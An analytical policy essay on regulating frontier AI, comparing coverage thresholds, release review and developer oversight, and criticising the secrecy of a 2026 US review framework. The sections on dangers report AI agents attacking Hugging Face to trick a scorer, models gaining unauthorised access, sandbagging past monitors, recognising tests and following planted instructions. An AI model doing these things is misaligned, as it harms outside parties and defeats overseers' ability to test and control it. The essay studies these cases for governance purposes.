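Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law uses a developer's spending, rather than any measurement of its models, to decide whether the developer is covered. It would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on developing or training models that learn from large, varied datasets and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks would count. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer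 the wording only as an illustration, and say legislators could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the test with a compute threshold.

Under a spending test, the law would cover a small model like o1-mini because it would cover the company that made it. Start-ups would mostly be exempt, and officials could concentrate on a few large companies. Legislators with little technical knowledge would also find companies' budgets easier to follow than changes in training methods.

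However, a spending test replaces technical disputes with accounting disputes. A developer that also sells cloud computing would have to decide how much of a shared data centre counts as AI research. A cautious developer that spent heavily on safety research might reach the threshold sooner than a careless one, if the law counted that work as model development. And an efficient developer could build a frontier model without spending $1 billion a year.

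SB 53 combines its compute threshold with the $500 million revenue test, which is based on the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliates. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold has lighter duties. The California State Assembly (2025) reports that an earlier version of the bill set the revenue figure at $100 million.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it is a poorer guide to what a company can build. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and still be exempt from most of the law. A company whose sales grew quickly could also avoid the fuller duties until the following year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover both companies earlier, because it is based on spending, including planned spending.

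Four invented cases show how far the triggers diverge. The European column assumes that each model is on sale in the EU.

| Developer and model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $10 billion in revenue and $5 billion in research spending releases a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | Presumes systemic risk | Applies in full | Covers the company |
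| The same company releases a small reasoning model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations | No presumption | Still covers the company, but does not treat this as a frontier model | Covers the company |
| Start-up with no revenue and $2 billion in research spending releases a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | Presumes systemic risk | Imposes only the lighter duties | Covers the company |
| Firm with $50 million in research spending releases a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations that has dangerous biological abilities | No presumption | Does not apply | Does not cover the firm |

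### Splitting the company to avoid the rule

A developer could try to escape a spending or revenue test by dividing itself into subsidiaries, each just below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this, because the same trick is familiar from other areas of law:

- in company law, courts can "pierce the veil", ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners when someone has abused it;
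- in bankruptcy, they can combine the assets and debts of related companies;
- in employment law, they can treat closely connected businesses as one employer;
- in banking, regulators can look at who controls a group of companies.

SB 53 addresses this problem by adding together the revenue of all companies that control one another or have the same controlling owner, even through intermediaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to hide one would be obvious.

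Partnerships are harder to deal with than sham subsidiaries. A technology giant might provide a young AI company with money and computing power in return for a minority stake. Unless the giant controls the smaller company, SB 53 doesn't count the giant's revenue, even though the giant's resources may have made the model possible.

A company might also avoid coverage by splitting a model's training between subsidiaries. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but has no similar rule for their computation. If one subsidiary did the pretraining and another the reinforcement learning, each could argue that it had not used 10²⁶ operations itself. A court might well reject such an obvious manoeuvre, but an explicit rule would avoid the dispute.

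Companies can avoid compute thresholds without restructuring, by stopping training just below them or by counting compute in a way that favours them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing how developers train their models. These audits would take officials' and engineers' time, perhaps without making anyone safer.

### The small firm with a dangerous model

A small firm whose model has dangerous abilities is a more serious problem for company triggers than evasion, because it can fall outside them without hiding anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if such abilities spread widely, regulating the largest developers would not be enough. They would still favor it, since those developers would have the most advanced models and possibly new kinds of risk. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. If only a few smaller firms could build dangerous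 models, a separate set of company rules might work. If many could, strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

SB 53 also recognises the gap. Its opening findings say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

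A lower threshold for a particular danger would help in some cases. The Biden administration's order generally set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A small company building such a model could have come under the order while an ordinary chatbot of the same size did not. But this works only when officials know in advance which kind of training data to worry about.

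### A threshold as a first screen

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only needs to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and officials can then correct its mistakes. Caputo thinks the European threshold will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with few resources need a definite way to choose among many models.

The EU can exempt models above the threshold and add models below it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, although its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel, based on evidence such as test results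 and the number of users. This could bring in both of the smaller models in the table. SB 53 has no such procedure.

However, a developer could use the removal procedure to win an exemption for a model that is as dangerous as before, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as rivals improve their models. Designation can cover a small model only if someone notices it and tests it.

Legislators can also let officials change the number, and the Commission can revise the European threshold without a new AI Act. Agreeing on a revision has been slow. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary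 legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's plans for the year. In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi.

The Commission moved faster on the lower threshold, which is only a non-binding guideline. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's consultation draft proposed 10²² operations, and the final guidelines raised this to 10²³ a few months later. The Commission had concluded that some of the small models it first used as examples were academic projects and did not represent the models the law was meant to cover.

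California can change which developers SB 53 covers only by passing a new law. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make such changes by regulation, but the California State Assembly reports that legislators removed this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can check.

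American agencies have struggled with such updates before. In the 1990s, export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the measure itself became obsolete, leaving the controls ineffective at best for several years.

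The Supreme Court has since made updating riskier for federal agencies. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Congress could still give an agency clear authority to define a frontier model. But if the statute let the agency change only the number of operations, the agency might be unable to switch to a better measure.

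That would be a serious limitation, because no single change to the European threshold would address both o1-mini and the growing number of ordinary models above 10²⁵. Raising it would exclude more of the ordinary models but leave capable small ones even further below it. Lowering it enough to include o1-mini would also bring in many models that pose little danger.

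## Which dangers each approach would catch

Even if a law covers the right models, officials can miss a danger by checking the wrong thing or checking too late. Release review is based on the assumptions that the danger lies in the model, shows up in tests, and begins when the developer releases the model. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports these assumptions for some dangers and contradicts them for others.

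### Does the danger lie in the model?

Models differ in how they behave. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in the company's public products, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The software and instructions around a model can matter just as much. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar measurement, in which a model's tendency to break into computer systems during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Officials who tested the model alone could therefore correctly reach the opposite conclusion from officials who tested the product.

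Reviewers need to test the product that customers will use, which may not exist until just before launch. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Developers also build new products on a model after releasing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

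Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of risk from a company's conduct were hypothetical, but there is now a real one, at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the lapse. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the company's disclosures, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed sooner. Testing the filters would not have shown that the company had not switched them on.

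### Do tests reveal the danger?

A model that can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest, so the problem may well grow.

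Many standard tests are even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

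The evidence conflicts on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the dispute. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested in their written reasoning. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with open-weight models and found at most small effects. Nayan and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. If an official learns that a model noticed the test, the result may still be right, but the official cannot rely on it.

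Testers already discount some results because models recognise that they are being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent when the model reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of a test without saying so.

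Tests can also exaggerate a danger, because a model may misbehave when it thinks the scenario is simulated. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI's own test of whether Astra stays within its task had found no violations, so it was clearly useful to have a second tester with a different scenario. But Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute did not know how far this affected its actions. If Astra attacks targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, those 60 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

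Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more like ordinary use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. They counted the misbehaviour in these replies, then compared the count with what happened after release. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

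The method still made large mistakes. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Its predictions for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The method also misses rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

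Reviewers using this method would need the developer's private conversation records. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only about 64 percent of the time. The best evidence for a release decision therefore comes from continuing access to the company, which developer oversight would provide.

Tests of ability give firmer evidence than tests of behaviour, but a model that fails one may still have the ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company is less confident in its assessment of the model's risks than it was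 in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

### Does the danger begin at release?

Misuse by customers generally begins at release, because that is when they get access to the model. Loss of control can begin earlier, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, each an instance of a model working on a task with tools, and meant them to work in isolation. But about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They were mainly trying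 to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them, and they obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

The agents behind most of the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which selected customers had been using since 26 June.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's security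 monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents the next day and announced this on 21 July.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report by Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and colleagues had spent six days at OpenAI, with access to more than a thousand complete transcripts, and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents did that week, but has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May and the company's response.

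Other models have also caused trouble during tests. Anthropic has identified four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, including one from January 2026 that it found only in August. Government testers face the same risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test for which the AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

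The six cases below assume strong versions of both approaches. Officials who review releases can block them, while those who oversee developers can inspect their work and order changes but cannot block a release.

### An open-weight release

Release review is most valuable for open-weight models, because it happens while officials can still stop a release that nobody can undo. Mistakenly delaying a model is less serious than mistakenly approving it, because the delay might last only a few months.

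Testing the model's safeguards would be of little use because anyone with the weights can remove them. Officials would need to know what the model can do without safeguards and after further training for a dangerous task. They would also have to allow for future scaffolding, which could make a model that seems safe at release dangerous a year later.

Overseers might learn months in advance that a company planned to publish a model's weights, and could check how thoroughly it was testing the model. But if the company ignored their concerns, they could only penalise it after release. The American framework of August 2026 leaves out open-weight models, the releases for which review matters most.

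### A hosted model that changes every few weeks

OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra system card on 22 September, a week before it added dots. If these are the launch dates and each launch had required a separate 30-day review, officials would have been doing all three at once at the end of August.

Reviewers could save time by examining only the larger changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the new model with Fable 5, which was already on sale, and reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall. Reviewers could spend less time on such a model. But a developer could then make many changes, each small compared with the previous version, that together produced a much more dangerous model.

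A mistake does less harm when a model runs on the developer's own computers than when its weights are open, because the developer can repair or withdraw it. Overseers can also keep collecting evidence after launch. They could require the developer to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur and then measure the real rate, as Williams and colleagues did. A developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to explain why. Some users might already have been harmed by then, so a large jump in ability would still justify an examination before launch.

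### Harm during internal testing

No release review would have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. The same is true of Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses heavily for coding and other internal work. Reviewers could have tested how GPT-5.6 Sol reacts to an impossible task, but only if they had thought of it. Protect Democracy points out that outside researchers cannot find out whether the American framework tests for this kind of failure.

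Overseers would not necessarily have prevented the attack either. OpenAI's own staff saw early signs and did not act on them effectively, and an official reading the quarterly summaries that California requires might have learned of the problem only after the attack. Requiring developers to monitor every internal test would probably have helped more. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates, with hindsight, that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An inspector could have found the gap beforehand by asking which tests nobody was monitoring. This kind of monitoring may become less effective, because OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

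Outside reviewers can also challenge a company's reasoning about its own risks. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from the company and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. According to The Decoder, after the Hugging Face attack METR urged developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. An overseer could require developers to keep these logs and carry out these investigations.

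### Stolen weights and training methods

Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them openly without review. The thief may take the model before its developer has added safeguards, and can remove any already in place. Release review can show how much damage a stolen copy could do, which helps officials decide how well the developer should guard the model. But it cannot show whether the developer's security works, and it provides no information about the theft of training methods.

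Overseers can inspect a company's security. In July, OpenAI's internal defences failed against its own models when its agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI has since encrypted saved versions of Astra and tightened access to them. An overseer could check these measures and have experts attack them to find weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

Even a well-defended company might lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. Officials could not get them back but could warn likely targets and help them prepare. Distillation is easier to stop because the developer can watch for suspicious accounts and close them.

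### A small or foreign developer

A small firm may fall below the thresholds for either approach. A foreign firm that does no business in a country has little reason to submit its models or admit inspectors, and people there can still download its open-weight models.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that tighter restrictions will not fully stop valuable technology from spreading, and notes that some countries prefer Chinese open-source models. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match its July agents' abilities soon. If OpenAI is right, many developers beyond the reach of American or European officials will have dangerous models.

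Officials can still test a model after its release and tell banks, hospitals and software companies what attackers can now do. The technical staff of a release review would be well suited to this work, while overseers' knowledge of a few large companies would help little. Foreign testers could also help, but Chatham House warns that the United States weakens the shared evidence needed in a crisis when it restricts allied safety institutes' access to its models.

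### Many interacting models

Testing one agent at a time would have underestimated the group that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Messages between agents also affected how they behaved. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then continued when another told it to go ahead. Others read the messages and refused to take part.

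Reviewers can stage such encounters. OpenAI built a simulated message board containing improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and never followed them. But OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements do not cover contact between agents working for the same user, which it noticed in internal testing. Reviewers cannot stage a model's encounters with other companies' future models.

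Overseers could monitor a developer's own agents while they work, and order the company to isolate them or shut them down. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives a reason to do so, reporting that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will not band together and escape a test. But once customers connect agents from several developers, no single developer may have a record of the whole exchange. Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving the organisation that deploys an agent the final say over its high-impact actions. Neither approach supervises such organisations unless they also develop frontier models.

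The table compares the two approaches under the same assumptions about officials' powers.

| Case | Officials who review releases | Officials who oversee developers | Stronger approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Learn the model's abilities before the weights spread, and can block release | May know the developer's plans months ahead, but can only penalise it after release | Release review |
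| Hosted model that changes every few weeks | Examine major versions before launch, and can delay them | Follow changes and incidents continuously, and can order repairs | Developer oversight, with reviews of large jumps in ability |
| Harm during internal testing | Learn nothing if the developer plans no release | Can check monitoring and isolation beforehand, and investigate afterwards | Developer oversight |
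| Theft of weights or methods | Learn how dangerous a stolen model would be, but not how secure it is | Can inspect security and order improvements before a theft, but cannot recover what a thief takes | Developer oversight |
| Small or foreign developer | Can test the model once it is available, and warn likely targets | Usually have no authority over the firm | Neither can prevent release, but testing gives a warning |
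| Many interacting models | Can stage some encounters before release | Can watch and stop one developer's agents, but may miss exchanges between companies' agents | Developer oversight within one company, and neither across companies |

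## Secrecy in government decisions

Officials can misuse or waste any power over models or companies, and outsiders can object only if they know something about the rules and the decisions. Protect Democracy made this the basis of its lawsuit over the August framework. Its case against the secrecy of the American review, which many other critics share, has four premises:

1. Developers cannot follow rules they cannot read.
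2. Nobody can effectively challenge a decision that officials have not explained.
3. Hidden criteria let officials favour some companies and punish others without anyone finding out.
4. Outsiders cannot learn whether the review makes anyone safer, so they cannot press for its mistakes to be corrected.

Only the premise about favour and punishment depends on officials behaving badly. The other premises would apply even if honest and competent people ran the review.

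### What the White House withheld

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the framework on 3 August 2026, it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the document. An official did not claim that the document was classified but, speaking generally about unclassified materials, said the White House was not "going to broadcast them to everyone".

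Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed the industry on 4 August. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says Microsoft and Nvidia would also learn them. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights were mostly left out, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

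Congress did not have the framework either. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which he and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. The NSA's director decides which models the review covers.

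On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. In their letter, the signatories conceded that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

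### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its participants and its legal basis. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. One agency replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records.

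Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group asked the court to make the agencies respond by the end of the month. It argued that each new model went through review under rules that outsiders could not examine in time to matter. It also pointed out that a state legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

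In mid-September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, which Protect Democracy gave to the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026) recounts in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blanked out almost everything. The pages showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

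The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government still refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them, based on the government's index.

| Records withheld | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and privilege for internal advice |
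| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege for internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity statute, and confidential business information |

The index shows that officials were still clearing partners almost seven weeks after the date on the framework, so the process was in use. The government also offered the draft order as its only record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That suggests officials may have had no separate legal basis in mind, although the draft could contain advice that identifies one.

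Some of the government's grounds for withholding the framework look weak. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August the White House treated the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or some passages may be sensitive. But an agency normally has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and the government maintains that nothing in the seven pages can be separated and released. The cybersecurity statute protects threat information that companies share with the government, and procedures written by officials do not obviously fit that description.

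The claim of privilege also has a problem, because the privilege mostly protects advice that officials give before a decision, not the policy they adopt. The president's own communications get broader but still limited protection. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same Washington court ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified presidential directive that it had circulated widely inside the government. The Trump administration has shared its framework outside the government, with private companies.

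The government has a stronger case for withholding the messages about partners, because it says the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. Courts also tend to defer to officials on national security, although they expect some detail. In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a case about intelligence records, a judge refused to accept "conclusory statements" as support for two of the exemptions claimed here, according to the Justice Department's summary.

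Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December. The framework remains unpublished. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public would get only the procedures, some correspondence and the names of partners. The group did not ask for classified thresholds, and a records request cannot produce reasons that officials never wrote down.

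### Unreadable rules and unexplained decisions

The premise that developers cannot read the rules is only partly true, because the companies that attended the August briefing know at least the outline of the procedure. Those companies build most of the American models that the review is likely to cover. A company that was not invited has to decide whether to join without having read the rules. Few small developers could train a model with exceptional hacking ability, so most of them lose little by not knowing how the review works. Not knowing how to apply to become a trusted partner hurts them more.

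No developer outside the classified process knows the threshold. A company can ask whether a model qualifies, but by then it has already started building the model, and the answer may tell it little. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an article in which Merve Hickok suggested that developers without security clearances might never learn how their own models scored.

The evidence for the premise about unexplained decisions is stronger. After the June letter, Anthropic had to work out what evidence would satisfy officials. It got the controls lifted by negotiating, and a smaller company would have had less to offer.

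Officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, then reportedly cleared a broad launch by 8 July. If OpenAI had thought the delay unjustified, it could have ignored the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It had no formal decision to challenge, and a court would have struggled to review a request that was not formally binding.

### Favour and punishment

Favouritism would be easiest to hide in the choice of trusted partners. A bank or security firm with early access to a powerful model can find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. It may also learn to build products on the model weeks before its competitors. Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, calls this industrial policy without accountability. She notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that roughly 100 organisations had access by early August and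 that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives hypothetical examples of how officials could abuse such a system. They could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. They could delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival company in which the president's family had invested. Or they could secretly demand political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

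None of this is known to have happened. Justin Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, told the court under penalty of perjury that journalists could not determine whether access had favoured insiders or benefactors, and he expressly did not allege that it had. The government's explanation in October makes one kind of favouritism a little less likely, because if the partners' names come from developers' customer lists, officials are not simply inviting their friends. But officials can still remove names, and nobody outside knows how often they do or why.

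Retaliation is easier to investigate because courts have considered a related case. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction against the designation challenged in her court and Trump's order that agencies stop using the company's models. Lin found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the government's position in a contract dispute, which would violate the First Amendment.

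In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the parallel designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers in wartime than to the company's likely financial losses. Their decision did not contradict Lin's view of the government's motives, because it rested on the balance of harms. Both her ruling and theirs were interim, and the Center for American Progress described the administration as still fighting the matter in court in August.

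Neither ruling concerned the June export controls or the August framework, so neither shows that the release reviews were a punishment. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Lin's ruling makes the fear of retaliation reasonable. Lin used officials' public attacks on Anthropic and their written reasons for the designation as evidence. If officials had delayed a model under an unpublished standard and given no reasons, a judge would have had much less to examine.

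Secrecy also makes it harder for honest officials to defend themselves. If the administration held Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard, it could prove this most simply by publishing the standard.

### Can anyone tell whether the review works?

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments of AI models. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly directed the center to stop. There is little public evidence of that directive, but the center clearly stopped publishing, since members of Congress were asking about it in August.

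Without those assessments, outsiders cannot judge the review in the obvious way, by comparing what officials found before a release with what happened afterwards. Congress also cannot easily adjust the review at present. If officials cleared a model and customers then used it for serious cyberattacks, Congress might give CAISI more staff or require different tests. If officials kept delaying models that turned out to be harmless, it might raise the threshold.

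Protect Democracy contrasts this with the response to the break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI and independent investigators published detailed reports within about six weeks. Other developers could use those reports to check their own test environments.

The British AI Security Institute is another comparison, because it publishes results on many of the same American models. Its December report on its hardest simulated network described the general design and the models' success without explaining how to carry out an attack. A government tester can evidently publish useful results about hacking ability, at least once a model is on sale.

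Some companies might also want to advertise that their models had completed the government's review, and De Mooy sees this as a way to encourage them to take part. But customers who do not know what the review requires cannot tell what completing it shows about a model. A hospital, for example, might reasonably assume that officials had checked whether the model gives safe answers, when they had checked only its ability to hack.

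### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model to pass any test they have seen. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise the standard emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. After American regulators exposed this in 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would add tests without describing them to manufacturers in advance. Even if an AI developer doesn't intend to cheat, test questions that appear online can end up in the training data of every later model, and scores are then a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

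Publishing findings can also help attackers. Suppose officials discover that a model is unusually good at breaking into the software that controls water pumps. If they published this before the utilities had repaired their systems, criminals would learn which model to use and what to attack. Publishing details of a jailbreak would be even more dangerous. Even the threshold might be revealing, because a standard written by the NSA could give foreign governments an idea of which attacks the agency considers difficult.

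A similar argument applies to hiding the names of trusted partners. An organisation with early access to a powerful model, perhaps with some safeguards removed, is an attractive target for spies. A published list would show spies which organisations to target. It might also identify companies that had asked for help because their defences were poor.

Companies may also share more if officials keep it confidential. This matters especially in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that expects officials to publish its failures can stop submitting models. It might also test less thoroughly if every alarming result could reach its competitors and investors. Aviation offers some support for this. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has received a huge number of reports since 1976. Pilots use it partly because the aviation regulator generally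 does not punish unintentional mistakes that they report promptly.

These are good reasons to hide test questions, unrepaired vulnerabilities and some business information, but much weaker reasons to hide the whole framework. Executive Order 14409 puts the classified measurements in a separate process, and the framework's seven pages of procedure are unlikely to contain a usable set of hacking tests. The White House has also described the framework to the companies with the greatest ability and incentive to game it, so withholding it from journalists and small developers does nothing to prevent gaming by those companies.

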